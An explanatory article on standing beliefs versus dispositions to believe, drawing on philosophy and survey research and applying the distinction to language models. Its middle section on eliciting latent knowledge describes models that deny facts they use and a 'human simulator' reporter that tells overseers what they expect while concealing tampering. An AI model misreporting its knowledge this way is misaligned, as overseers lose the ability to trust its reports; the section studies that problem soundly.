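# Standing belief and the disposition to believe in language models

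## What it means to believe something without thinking of it

A standing belief is one that a person holds even when not thinking about it. Most adults in Europe believe that Paris is the capital of France, and they go on believing it while they cook dinner or sleep. Philosophers contrast this with a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form a belief once the question comes up. The distinction affects how many beliefs we count a person as having, and what we take a belief to be. It also applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models correctly answer an enormous number of questions, including many they were never asked in training, and it is often unclear whether a model already had such an answer or put it together on the spot.

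In philosophy, a belief is roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, last revised 2023). It requires no reflection and doesn't imply the doubt that "I believe so" often does in ordinary English. People believe that they have heads and that the coffee mug is on the desk. They can think about only a few such things at once, so philosophers need a way to talk about the rest.

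### Four terms

An occurrent belief, also called a judgment, is one that is active in thought at the moment. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve watches a sparrow take a dust bath and thinks that birds are cute. When her attention moves elsewhere, the belief becomes a standing one. In the Gifford Lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, the philosopher H. H. Price says that for many years he had believed, on his teachers' authority, that Rome was founded in 753 BC, although he rarely thought about it. If a belief ended whenever attention left it, people would lose most of their beliefs every time they fell asleep.

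A standing belief can be short-lived. Price's motorist, who takes a mirage for a pool of water on the road, holds that belief for a second or two. Some standing beliefs come to mind at the slightest prompt and others only with the right one, so a single failure to produce an answer is weak evidence that the belief is missing.

A disposition to believe a proposition is a readiness to form that belief, not yet held, on considering the proposition. If it is raining, someone in a room with the curtains drawn is ready to believe that it is as soon as they look out. This readiness comes from their working eyesight, and few people would say that they already believe it is raining.

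A person who has learned that there are eight planets will agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than a thousand. It seems natural to say that they already believed all this, yet it is implausible that their memory holds a separate entry for every number. Some philosophers therefore say that a person can tacitly believe a proposition they have never considered, usually because it follows easily from what they have stored. On one version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Daniel Dennett, the person must be able to derive the proposition swiftly. Swiftness comes in degrees, so this test draws no sharp line between what people tacitly believe and what they could merely work out.

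Three propositions illustrate how the terms differ. The second, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is about Ronald McDonald, the clown from the hamburger advertisements.

| Proposition | Occurrent belief | Standing belief | Disposition to believe | Tacit belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | While someone is answering a quiz question about it | The rest of the time, for anyone who has learned it | Only in people who have not learned it but would accept it from an atlas | No: memory holds the proposition itself |
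| Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States | While someone is considering it, perhaps for the first time now | Afterwards, if the thought stays in memory | Before anyone raised it, on one view | Before anyone raised it, on the rival view |
| 245 + 382 = 627 | On finishing the sum | Afterwards, for those who remember the result | Beforehand, in anyone who can add | Doubtful: it follows from what people know, but only after several steps |

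A person who has never thought about whether Ronald McDonald was president would immediately deny that he had been. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether that readiness is already a belief, called a "tacit belief", or only a "disposition to believe", meaning a disposition to form the belief.

The sum differs from the other cases because most adults would have to add the columns and carry a one before they accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as one of the indefinitely many things that people can *potentially* believe. But if the test for tacit belief is how quickly someone can derive a claim, people who calculate quickly tacitly believe sums that slower people do not. That result is slightly odd for people, and odder for machines that do arithmetic in microseconds.

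### Two uses of "dispositional"

Philosophers often call standing beliefs "dispositional beliefs", which invites confusion with a theory called dispositionalism.

Salt is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve if put in water. Similarly, Harry can believe all week that plaid ties are hideous without thinking about ties, and the thought would occur to him if he saw one. Calling his belief "dispositional" means only that he is not thinking of it at the moment, and people with very different theories of belief can all use the word this way. Representationalists, for example, hold that believing something requires an internal representation with that content, which the mind uses as a belief. If Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, does not think about snails for several days, and then recalls the fact during a video about molluscs, a representationalist would say that Kai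 had a dispositional belief in the meantime because a record of the fact was stored in memory.

According to dispositionalism, all belief consists in being disposed to act, think and feel as someone who takes the belief to be true would, regardless of the believer's internal workings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing a proposition means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that proposition, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Eric Schwitzgebel's version, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, includes dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences as well as dispositions to behave.

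Price saw that even those who think believing is fundamentally a mental event must grant that people believe things in their sleep. The two sides disagree only about whether there are also events of believing. A strict dispositionalist says there are none. On this view, when Harry thinks "that tie is hideous", the thought manifests his belief, as dissolving manifests solubility, and the belief itself is the standing condition.

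Price also concluded, and found it rather disturbing, that if belief is a disposition, people learn what they themselves believe by generalising from what they do, say and feel, much as they learn that they are timid. Ascribing a disposition means making a series of claims about what would happen in various circumstances, most of which never arise, and nobody can check all those claims by looking inward on one occasion. On this view, one sincere "yes" is only evidence of a belief.

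Some philosophers, to make matters worse, use "dispositional" for tacit beliefs too. "Standing" is the safer word for Harry's opinion of ties.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. Its output for a given text depends on its weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Large models have many billions of weights.

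Training sets the network's weights, which start out random, as do its predictions. A training program feeds the network passages from an enormous body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and thousands like it, so a network that predicts such text well gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", even though no programmer entered that sentence into the network. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on ratings from people or automatic graders, so that it responds as an assistant would.

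In ordinary use, the weights are fixed and are the same for every user. The network turns the user's text, called the prompt, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses the weights to combine the results of the layer before it. These intermediate results, called activations, depend on the input and do not change the weights. A single pass through all the layers yields probabilities for the next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete.

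A single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can perform. Models can take more steps by writing out their reasoning. Asked for 245 + 382, a model may give the result immediately, or it may first write that 5 and 2 make 7, that 4 and 8 make 12, and so on. Each written step becomes part of the input to later passes. Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before answering. The prompt can also already contain the answer, for instance in a document the user has pasted in.

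Standing beliefs can be matched with a model's weights, which persist, and occurrent beliefs with its activations, which come and go. The philosopher David Chalmers has discussed belief in models in these terms. The match is helpful, but it does not yet establish which propositions the weights contain.

### The same answer by different routes

*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument that language models have beliefs. Many models can correctly name the capital of France, so people naturally take them to know that it is Paris. Knowledge is a special kind of belief, so the models have beliefs. This is fairly persuasive for Paris, but a correct answer is evidence about what the model believes when it answers. The argument needs something more to show what the model believed a minute earlier, when nobody had asked.

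With language models the extra step is hard to supply, because the same weights hold both what the network has learned about France and its ability to work out answers that were not in its training text. In the earlier sum, the user reads "627" whether the answer was stored or computed. It was stored if the string "245 + 382 = 627" occurred in the training text often enough for the network to retrieve the result more or less directly. It was computed if the network learned a general way of adding and applied it to these two numbers, within one pass or over several written lines.

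The other two propositions raise the same doubt to different degrees. A model's training text might have included a joke about a McDonald presidency, or the model might infer the answer from the fact that Ronald McDonald is an advertising character. Retrieval is far more likely for the sentence about Paris, but the evidence for this is how common the sentence is in training text, not the answer itself.

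*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports a related gap for information in a model's prompt. A model can make the same prediction after receiving a list of outcomes, a summary of them, or a stated rate, or after an experimenter alters its activations. The study measured how much evidence stood behind the prediction in nine models by testing how far new evidence would move it. In the models with 8 to 12 billion weights, a summary counted for about as much as a few dozen individually listed observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. The effect of a stated rate also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Under one question, no amount of evidence moved the rate; under another with the same correct answer, the rate counted for as much as 54 observations. The study concludes that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out how much weight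 to give it each time from the text in their context. A model's current answer can therefore fail to determine even what the model will say next.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

People who oversee AI systems would like to ask a model what it knows and get a true answer, but training a model to predict text does not guarantee this. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such a model will deny a fact it relies on elsewhere if the denial is the more probable continuation of the text. In the extreme case, it writes in Danish that it does not speak Danish.

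The best-known statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A network takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People then judge which predicted footage looks good. Some sequences of actions tamper with the camera, so that the diamond appears to be safe when it is gone. A network that predicts this footage accurately must have taken the tampering into account. In that sense it "knows" something that the people watching do not, and the task is to train it to report it. In a talk with the same title, Christiano gave the more everyday example of a network that predicts video, which may infer the positions and speeds of objects because that helps it predict the next frame.

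An obvious remedy is to add a question-answering component, a "reporter", and train it on cases so simple that people are sure of the right answer. Two very different reporters would pass that training. A "direct translator" puts what the network has worked out about the room into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. They give the same answers except when the footage would fool a person. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no feedback-based training method that depends only on a system's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

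None of this work depends on whether the model had the knowledge before the question was asked. In stating the problem, Friedl and colleagues use "latent" to mean hidden from the person who asks. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge. They offer informal signs instead, including that some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the fact and that this tracking improves the network's predictions. Knowledge of a fact that the network works out on the spot can show these signs. The tampering in the SmartVault example is such a fact, since it belongs to a particular plan that the network may never have processed before. The network's knowledge of it looks more like an occurrent belief than a standing one.

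They come close to the distinction in an appendix. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". Ordinarily he says it because he remembers it. But suppose someone has hollowed out the relevant part of his brain and installed a tiny machine that computes the answer and makes him say it. They write that it would then be plainly wrong to explain the answer by saying he learned it in school. They are concerned with hidden interference in Bob's head, but the example also shows that a correct "Paris" can have more than one explanation.

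The difference between a standing belief and a disposition to believe matters in practice to a developer who wants honest reports from a model. If the model has a standing belief and asserts the opposite, it has misreported what it believes, and the developer would try to make it more honest. If it had only a disposition to believe, it had no belief to conceal before the question was asked, and the wording of the question may have influenced its answer. The developer would then do better to correct a wrong answer by giving the model more information or more room to reason.

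## Arguments over whether people believe what they have never considered

Few people have ever wondered whether zebras in the wild wear overcoats, but anyone would say at once that they do not. The best-known argument that people did not already believe this is Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (*Noûs*, 1994), which holds that they had only a disposition to believe it. In the paper's central claim, quoted in Paterson's *Doxastic Dispositions* (2018), Audi grants that prior belief may be "the readiest explanation of our spontaneous answers" but denies that it is the best one. He says that those who explain the answers this way credit us with far more beliefs than we have.

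### How Audi draws the line

Audi describes a disposition by its realization conditions, which set it off, and its constitutive manifestations, which are what then happens. Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, gives the example of a fragile glass. Pressure is the realization condition, and shattering is a constitutive manifestation because a disposition that had nothing to do with breaking would not be fragility.

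Standing beliefs and dispositions to believe differ in both respects. One of Audi's later examples is his belief that he is a conscientious citizen, which he has even in dreamless sleep. This belief can manifest as a statement, as when someone asks whether he intends to vote and he says that he is such a citizen, or as a thought, an action or an inference. A disposition to believe manifests as a new belief. Byerly is disposed to believe that he is seeing a black cat when he has the right visual experience, and to believe that something is morally wrong when a situation disgusts him. He is also disposed to believe *q* once he believes both *p* and "if *p* then *q*". He need not have any belief on the matter before he has the experience, feels the disgust or believes the premises.

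The difference between a standing belief and a disposition to believe is like the difference between a file that a computer has stored but is not displaying and one that it has yet to generate. Either may appear a moment after someone presses a key.

People form beliefs very fast, so Audi can discount the speed of the zebra answer as evidence of an earlier belief. Someone who opens a door and finds a black cat can report it immediately, and nobody supposes that they already believed it was there. We have to assume this ability to explain how people answer questions about new scenes. If it also explains the answer about zebras, we don't need to assume an enormous stock of beliefs that nobody ever formed. This argument from economy does not rule out that some quick answers to new questions come from earlier beliefs.

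If beliefs are themselves dispositions, people who are disposed to say that zebras don't wear overcoats may seem to believe it already. Paterson replies that a thing can be disposed to acquire a disposition. Spectacles that darken in sunlight reflect light differently once they have darkened, but indoors they are only disposed to acquire that property. The comparison shows that Audi's distinction between believing something and being disposed to believe it makes sense even if beliefs are dispositions. It doesn't show which of the two is true of people who have never considered whether zebras wear overcoats. This is hard to test because the usual way to find out what people think is to ask them, and asking may produce the belief. An optician, by contrast, can test the clear lenses without taking them into the sun.

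Audi's distinction also depends on memory keeping what people have learned. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, argues that it mostly does not. According to the standard view in psychology, memory keeps fragments and gists, and people construct the content of a memory when they recall it. Frise concludes that if representationalism is true, people have no stored beliefs. Someone who is not thinking about the phone in their pocket would only be disposed to believe that it is there. Frise allows that a few well-memorised facts might survive unaltered, though he finds it odd to say that people have stored beliefs in only those. He stays neutral on whether representationalism is true, but a representationalist who accepts Audi's distinction has to show that memory stores the fact about the phone and not the one about the zebras.

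### The case for countless beliefs

The zebra example comes from Daniel Dennett, whose *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975) uses such examples to argue against the idea that beliefs are sentences written in the brain, since the brain would need to hold endlessly many of them. Robert Cummins's example is the belief that crocodiles do not wear silk pyjamas. In *Tacit Belief* (1986), William Lycan describes his wife Mary, who has just told him that his tie looks like a fairground prize. He says we would routinely suppose that she also believes many other things, such as that she is less than eighteen feet tall and that snow in Stockholm does not instantly turn bright orange when it lands.

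Hartry Field's *Mental Representation* (1978) allows for beliefs a person has never considered by dividing beliefs into a stored core and whatever obviously follows from it. On this view, Mary, who has stored her actual height, tacitly believes that she is under eighteen feet tall.

Ordinary speech favours Field and Lycan. It would be strange to say that Mary had no opinion about whether she was taller than eighteen feet until her husband brought it up, or that she learned something when he did. People's reactions favour them too. If a zebra in an overcoat walked past, people would be surprised without first having to ask themselves whether zebras wear overcoats. Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) counts surprise among the reactions that make up a belief. For example, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to be surprised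 on finding none.

Surprise is useful evidence of belief because it does not depend on anyone asking a question, but it is not very specific. A person would be surprised by a zebra in a bowler hat or a zebra on roller skates. A general expectation of what zebras look like would explain both reactions, without a separate belief about hats or skates.

Paterson objects that Lycan's view gives Mary infinitely many beliefs, which he finds implausible, since she would also believe that she is not over nineteen feet tall, not over twenty, and so on. This objection works only if each belief is a separate item in the mind, which defenders of tacit belief deny. Mary's actual height makes it true that she is shorter than infinitely many lengths, and nobody finds that extravagant. If tacit beliefs are likewise just different ways of describing a small stored core, having infinitely many of them is no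 more of a problem.

Mark Crimmins takes a middle position in *Tacitness and Virtual Beliefs* (1992). He holds that Mary has no explicit belief about eighteen feet, but it is *as if* she had one, and this is what we report when we say that she believes it. He can therefore agree with Audi that nothing about eighteen feet is in her memory and with Lycan that the ordinary report is true. He also need not claim that she would derive the answer from anything in particular. However, it is hard to say in which respects a person must resemble someone who has the explicit belief. Mary might answer questions as such a person would, for instance, but not act or reason as they would.

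### Agreeing when someone asks

The simplest test of whether someone believes a claim is whether they would agree with it if asked. This matches how people learn one another's opinions, and it requires no theory of what is in the head. It also correctly implies that people keep their beliefs while asleep, since they would agree if they were awake and someone asked.

The main problem is that the question can create the belief it is supposed to detect. Sometimes the question itself provides the evidence. Someone who has been alone all morning will truthfully say yes when asked, "Has anyone spoken to you in the last minute?", but they did not believe this before the question, when it was not yet true. In other cases the question draws attention to evidence that was already available. Someone who has been raising their voice over the noise of a restaurant may realise how loud they are only when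 a friend asks.

A question can also prompt reasoning. Most people who are asked whether two months in a row have 31 days will say yes after going through the calendar as far as July and August. They already had all the information they needed, but few would claim to have believed it before they were asked.

Philosophers have found the same problem with other dispositions. C. B. Martin describes a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. Touching the wire would make current flow, which is the obvious test for a live wire, but the wire is dead until it is touched. Similarly, a person who works out the answer about the months when asked may not have believed it before the question.

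One repair is to disregard agreement that depends on new evidence. Frise discusses an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a train passenger has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. The passenger could form well-founded beliefs about the landscape just by opening his eyes, but he does not hold those beliefs yet. Frise notes that dispositionalists handle such cases by excluding dispositions that require new information from the senses. This solves the cases of the passenger and the question about being spoken to, but not the case of the months, which involves no new information.

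Excluding inference as well would resolve the example of the months. But we would then need to know whether the person inferred the answer or remembered it, which is what the test was meant to determine. Response speed is the natural substitute, but as Audi's argument shows, a fast answer can still be newly formed.

Frise suggests a different filter. He defines a "D-belief" as the nearest thing to a stored belief that people would have if memory stored none. A person D-believes *p* if they meet three conditions:

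- they are disposed to believe *p*;
- they are disposed to believe that they believed it before;
- they are not disposed to think that their most recent attitude to *p* was something other than belief, such as doubt.

The passenger fails the test because, on opening his eyes, he would not think that he had already held a view about those particular fields. But the test depends partly on a person's sense of their own past. Mary would probably say that of course she had always believed she was under eighteen feet tall. If so, she D-believes it, though she had never considered it. Frise's filter separates answers that feel new from answers that feel familiar, and a truth can feel familiar to someone who has never considered it.

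A person can also sincerely agree with a claim without acting as if it were true. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel appeals to Gilbert Ryle's point that people show a belief in many ways. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin is disposed to say so, to object when others deny it, to skate warily and to shudder. A person who sincerely says that the ice is thin but skates across it without a care has only some of these dispositions, so on Schwitzgebel's view their agreement does not settle what they believe.

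### A belief without the disposition to judge

Agreement may not even be necessary for belief. In *Phenomenal Dispositions*, Schiller argues against the theory that believing something is simply being disposed to judge it true. Judging something true means having the thought with commitment. Someone who likes to imagine flying home from the office on a dragon often has that thought but does not judge it true. The theory implies that a person who believes *p* would judge *p* true if it occurred to them.

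Schiller's counterexample is Tom, who takes his office keys out of his pocket while he exercises at the gym. Normally he pockets them when he has finished and walks across campus to his office. Today he forgets them and sets off as usual. He is deliberately going to a room that he can't enter without a key, so he seems to believe he has his keys. But if someone asked him where they were, he might well realise at once that they were still at the gym. Tom therefore believes that the keys are in his pocket but is disposed to judge that they are not.

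Schiller argues that Tom's behaviour is too flexible to be just a habit. Tom might plan to fetch something from his car, whose key is on the same ring, or choose the side entrance, which needs a key, over the unlocked front door. His belief that he has his keys explains these departures from routine, whereas habit does not.

Schiller adds that there is no psychological difference between Tom and a man who really did pocket his keys, so anyone who attributes Tom's walk to habit must say the same of the other man's. This seems wrong, because the two would answer the question differently, presumably because they remember different things. But the point about flexibility does not depend on this claim.

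Another reply is that Tom believes all along that his keys are at the gym, since that is what he would say if asked. But this supposed belief has no effect on what he does. He walks away from the gym, plans his snack and thinks about which door to use, as though he had the keys. Some would say instead that Tom has two contradictory beliefs. Schiller points out that this does not help the theory he is attacking, which would still have to explain Tom's belief that the keys are in his pocket.

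The question might have destroyed a disposition that Tom had until then. Philosophers call a disposition that disappears when tested "finkish", and they use the same word for the reverse case, Martin's wire. Schiller thinks Tom's case is different because considering the question both tests him and changes him, with no separate device involved. It is not clear why this should matter. It matters more that considering the question makes Tom draw on his memory of the cupholder, which had played no part in guiding him.

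Schiller says his argument applies only to theories that identify a belief with a disposition to have conscious thoughts. Under a theory that also counts dispositions to act, Tom can still count as believing he has his keys because of how he behaves. His case is still a reason to be careful about asking, since it shows that a question can remove a belief as well as produce one, as in the example of the months.

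### Following obviously from what the person remembers

A second test, from Field's proposal, is whether the proposition follows obviously from what the person has stored. It accounts for the belief that there are fewer than ten planets without anyone having to ask the person. H. H. Price says in his Gifford Lectures that a belief normally extends to at least some of its consequences, because people who believe something also want to know what follows from it.

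Price also describes someone on a walk who is tired, frightened, flustered or half asleep, and so fails to notice that what he sees bears on a proposition he believes. In Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Smith holds a lit match near a fuel tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that an open flame can ignite petrol and that the match has an open flame, and he does not want to die. He has not put these premises together to reach the obvious conclusion that this is dangerous, and if he already believed it tacitly, the belief did not stop him.

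The answer depends largely on how beliefs are stored. Suppose that people remember the solar system in a form like a map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a map of the planets represents at once that there are fewer than nine of them, fewer than ten, and so on. If people stored a list of sentences instead, they would have to infer each of these from the sentence that there are eight. If memory is map-like, some propositions that people have never considered are already represented there, and Field's division between core and consequences does not apply to them. But a map also represents countless relations between its parts that nobody has noticed, and it seems wrong to say that people believe all of those.

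### From obvious consequences to all consequences

A worse problem arises if the test becomes a general rule that anyone who believes something also believes whatever obviously follows from it. Philosophers call this kind of rule a closure principle. If *p* obviously implies *q*, and *q* obviously implies *r*, then by this rule someone who believes *p* also believes *q*, and therefore *r*. A long proof is a series of short steps, each obvious given the lines before it, so the rule implies that people believe everything they could ever prove from their initial beliefs.

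In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, a result that by his own account took him years of Sundays to find. Checking it requires only multiplication, carrying and addition. The closure rule therefore implies that anyone who had mastered these at school, including Cole, already believed the result before he found it.

Some theories of belief content also imply that people believe things they have never considered. Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so they all have the same content. It seems to follow that anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that the cosine of 0 is 1. Stalnaker avoids this by saying that mathematical beliefs are about sentences. On his view, a person might believe that the sentence "1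 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth without believing the same of the sentence about the cosine. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that few philosophers follow him.

The simplest way to stop the chain of inferences is to apply the rule only to stored beliefs, so that people tacitly believe whatever follows obviously from those. Mary can then tacitly believe that she is under eighteen feet tall without believing everything that could be inferred from that belief in further obvious steps. The drawback is that she may tacitly believe one thing but not another that follows from it just as obviously.

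Dennett's requirement that the person be able to derive the proposition *swiftly* makes it easier to see why the chain should break. If each step takes a fifth of a second, ten steps take two seconds and a thousand take more than three minutes, so a derivation made of swift steps need not be swift. The requirement therefore blocks the argument for Cole's result without putting the boundary at any particular step.

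Cherniak explains that no real believer could satisfy the unrestricted rule, because people have limited memory and time. A standard way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to draw up a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false. Each additional independent proposition doubles the number of lines, so *n* propositions need 2ⁿ. Cherniak imagines a physically ideal computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had started at the beginning of the universe, it would not yet have finished the table for 138 propositions.

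He therefore replaces the ideal with a minimal requirement. To count as having beliefs, a person must make *some* of the sound inferences that would be appropriate given what they believe and want, but need not make all of them. Which inferences we can reasonably expect depends on how hard they are for human beings, which is a question for psychology because logic does not distinguish easy inferences from difficult ones. Smith can overlook the danger of the match and still have beliefs, as long as he does not always fail in this way.

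Cherniak's limits are a reply to the claim that we believe everything our beliefs entail, but they leave Audi's question open. Someone who could easily draw a conclusion but has not yet done so has what Audi describes as a disposition to believe it. Cherniak's requirement would be met whether we said that the person already believed the conclusion or that they believed it only once they had drawn it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many functionalists accept that reflecting on propositions from which *p* straightforwardly follows, if one believes them, typically causes the belief that *p*. This suggests the second answer, since it would be odd for reflection to cause a belief that the person already had.

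### Explaining what the person already does

Beliefs are supposed to explain behaviour, so another test is whether a proposition already helps to explain something the person does. By this test, Tom clearly believes that he has his keys. The test also suits beliefs that guide action too quickly for reflection. Paterson's Katy knocks a precious glass from a cupboard and catches it without thinking, and her belief that the glass is valuable helps to explain the catch.

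As it stands, the test would exclude the zebra example, as Audi would want, but it would also exclude some ordinary beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an American who never travels may well believe that there is at least one church in Nice, though this belief may never affect anything the person does.

We could say instead that a belief must be able to explain behaviour if the occasion arose. The church example would then count as a belief again, but so would the zebra example. Someone designing a zebra costume for a realistic nature film would leave out the overcoat, and we could explain that decision by citing a belief that zebras don't wear overcoats.

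In the Gifford Lecture *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, Price observes that not doing something can also manifest a belief. A driver who believes that she is on the right road does not turn back. By that standard, everyone manifests the belief that zebras do not wear overcoats by never wondering what size would fit one. But people leave many things undone without having any belief about them. The driver's inaction is informative because she might realistically have turned back, whereas nobody was likely to wonder about a zebra's overcoat size.

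The test can also count too many things as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Dennett's example of a chess program that almost always tries to bring its queen out early. Nobody wrote "get the queen out early" into the program, and the instruction does not follow swiftly from anything they did write. The tendency emerges from many separate strategies. An opponent could explain and predict the program's moves by saying that it believes it should bring out its queen early, yet it has no stored representation of that rule. Those who think belief is just a pattern of behaviour may accept that the program has this belief. Others will say that the pattern must also have the right kind of cause, so the success of the opponent's explanation is not enough to establish belief.

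### Serving as a reason for other beliefs

The last test is whether the proposition can already support other beliefs. Goldman's passenger, with his eyes still shut, cannot conclude that the train has left the mountains. He is ready to learn what the landscape is like, but until he does, he has no facts about it to reason from. The test therefore gives the right answer where asking whether he would agree gave the wrong one, and applying it does not require mentioning the proposition.

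Tom, in Schiller's example, passes this test. The office manager has told him to get his key copied the next time he is out with his keys. On his way back from the gym, Tom thinks that he should do this after his snack. The thought makes sense only if he takes himself to have his keys with him, though he has not considered whether he does.

Mary's case is harder. Suppose she comes to a bridge with a sign giving its height as eighteen feet, and concludes that she will fit under it. Her reason could be that she is less than eighteen feet tall, in which case she seems to have believed this before she reached the bridge. But she could equally have reached the same conclusion by comparing her actual height with the number on the sign. In that case, she either formed the belief that she is less than eighteen feet tall at the bridge, or drew her conclusion without forming it.

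Another problem with saying that people believe every obvious consequence of their beliefs is that it seems to give them too many reasons. Someone who knows that there are eight planets has a good reason to think that there are fewer than a thousand. If they also tacitly believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, they seem to have hundreds of reasons for the same conclusion, although their evidence has not improved. A defender of tacit belief can reply that these reasons get all their support from the stored belief and add nothing to it. That is plausible, but it implies that a tacit belief gives no independent support to other beliefs.

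A stored belief can survive the loss of the evidence that first led to it. Goldman describes a man, Ichabod, who formed a belief years ago on excellent evidence. He has since forgotten all the evidence, but he still affirms the belief without hesitation whenever he thinks of it. A tacit belief could not outlast its basis. Someone who forgets that there are eight planets will normally also lose the tacit belief that there are fewer than ten. If they had once considered that there are fewer than ten, and remembered it, they may still believe it.

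## Experiments on whether people recall an answer or form it when asked

Audi uses everyday cases to show that people can form a new belief about as quickly as they can report an old one. Psychologists and survey researchers have gathered more systematic evidence by asking people about things they could not have had a view on, or by teaching them a fixed set of facts and then timing their answers.

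### Opinions about a law that did not exist

In a survey published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. When the interviewer began by offering them the chance to say they didn't know or had no opinion, the share fell to a tenth or less.

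The law was imaginary, so none of these people could have learned about it before the interview, and their answers were not reports of a standing belief. Offering "don't know" as an option also strongly affected whether people gave an opinion. The researchers asked similar groups about the same law, and most of those who gave an opinion when "don't know" was not offered would presumably have declined to give one if it had been.

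It is less clear whether the people who answered believed what they said. Some may have guessed what a Public Affairs Act would do and applied their general view of government, forming a new opinion from old ones. Others may have picked an answer to avoid looking ignorant, and had no belief about the act even afterwards. Offering a "don't know" option discourages both kinds of answer, but it may also discourage answers from people who hold a weak opinion on a real law, so it doesn't reliably test for standing beliefs either.

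### Answers that change between interviews

With real issues, researchers cannot be sure in advance who has an opinion, so the political scientist Philip Converse checked whether people gave the same answer twice. In a 1964 essay, he used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 out of 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 out of 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. He estimated that about 18 out of 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

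Converse found that people's answers from two years earlier and from four years earlier predicted their current answers about equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. He proposed that the public consists of people with fixed opinions on an issue and people who answer at random. The 13 in 20 would then be 6 people with fixed opinions and 7 of the other 14, who picked the same side twice by chance.

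If this proposal is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. Converse tested this on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. He chose it because the issue was remote from most people's lives and little had happened in those years to change anyone's mind. The answers fitted the prediction almost perfectly, and he estimated that under 20 per cent of the electorate had real opinions on the question. Answers to other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

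A consistent answer is weak evidence of a belief if Converse is right that 14 in 20 people answer at random. By chance, three or four of those 14 will take the same side in all three interviews. They will look just like the 6 with fixed opinions, so more than a third of the people who seem to have a settled view will not have one. Consistency can also come from reliable reasoning. Someone who adds 245 and 382 afresh every year will say 627 every time without remembering it.

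Changing answers are easier to interpret, but they do not prove that a person had no opinion. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reanalyses the same interviews and rejects the conclusion that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes, partly on the ground that an attitude can allow for some variation in what a person says. For example, someone may believe both that poor families need better housing and that governments waste money. Whether they say the government should build houses may depend on which belief comes to mind.

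Converse also considered whether the questions were badly written. He found that people who had shown an interest in an issue elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the same questions, nearly as stable as people's party loyalties. Bad wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the unstable answers. Everyone else may still have had mixed feelings, since people who care about an issue have probably done more to reconcile their views on it. A respondent who keeps switching sides probably has no settled belief about the exact proposition in the question, but may still have several beliefs relevant to it.

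### Judging plausibility instead of remembering

Laboratory experiments let the experimenter decide what people learn. In two experiments that the psychologist Lynne Reder published in 1982, people read short stories and then saw single sentences. One group judged whether each sentence had appeared in the story. Another judged whether it was plausible given the story, which often required an inference. Durgunoglu and Jehng (1991), in *Elaborative Inferences on an Expository Text*, report that plausibility judgments had no advantage when the test came straight after the reading, but were faster and more accurate than judgments about what had appeared when the test came after a delay. By then, people had become much worse at recognising sentences, but their ability to judge what fitted the story had declined less.

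According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Factors that Affect Strategy Selection in Question Answering*, Reder's work was among the first to show that people do not always search memory for an answer first. Psychologists had generally assumed that people start to reason only if that search fails. Since a person may reach an answer without retrieving it, even when memory contains it, a quick and correct "yes" to a sentence someone has read does not show that they retrieved it.

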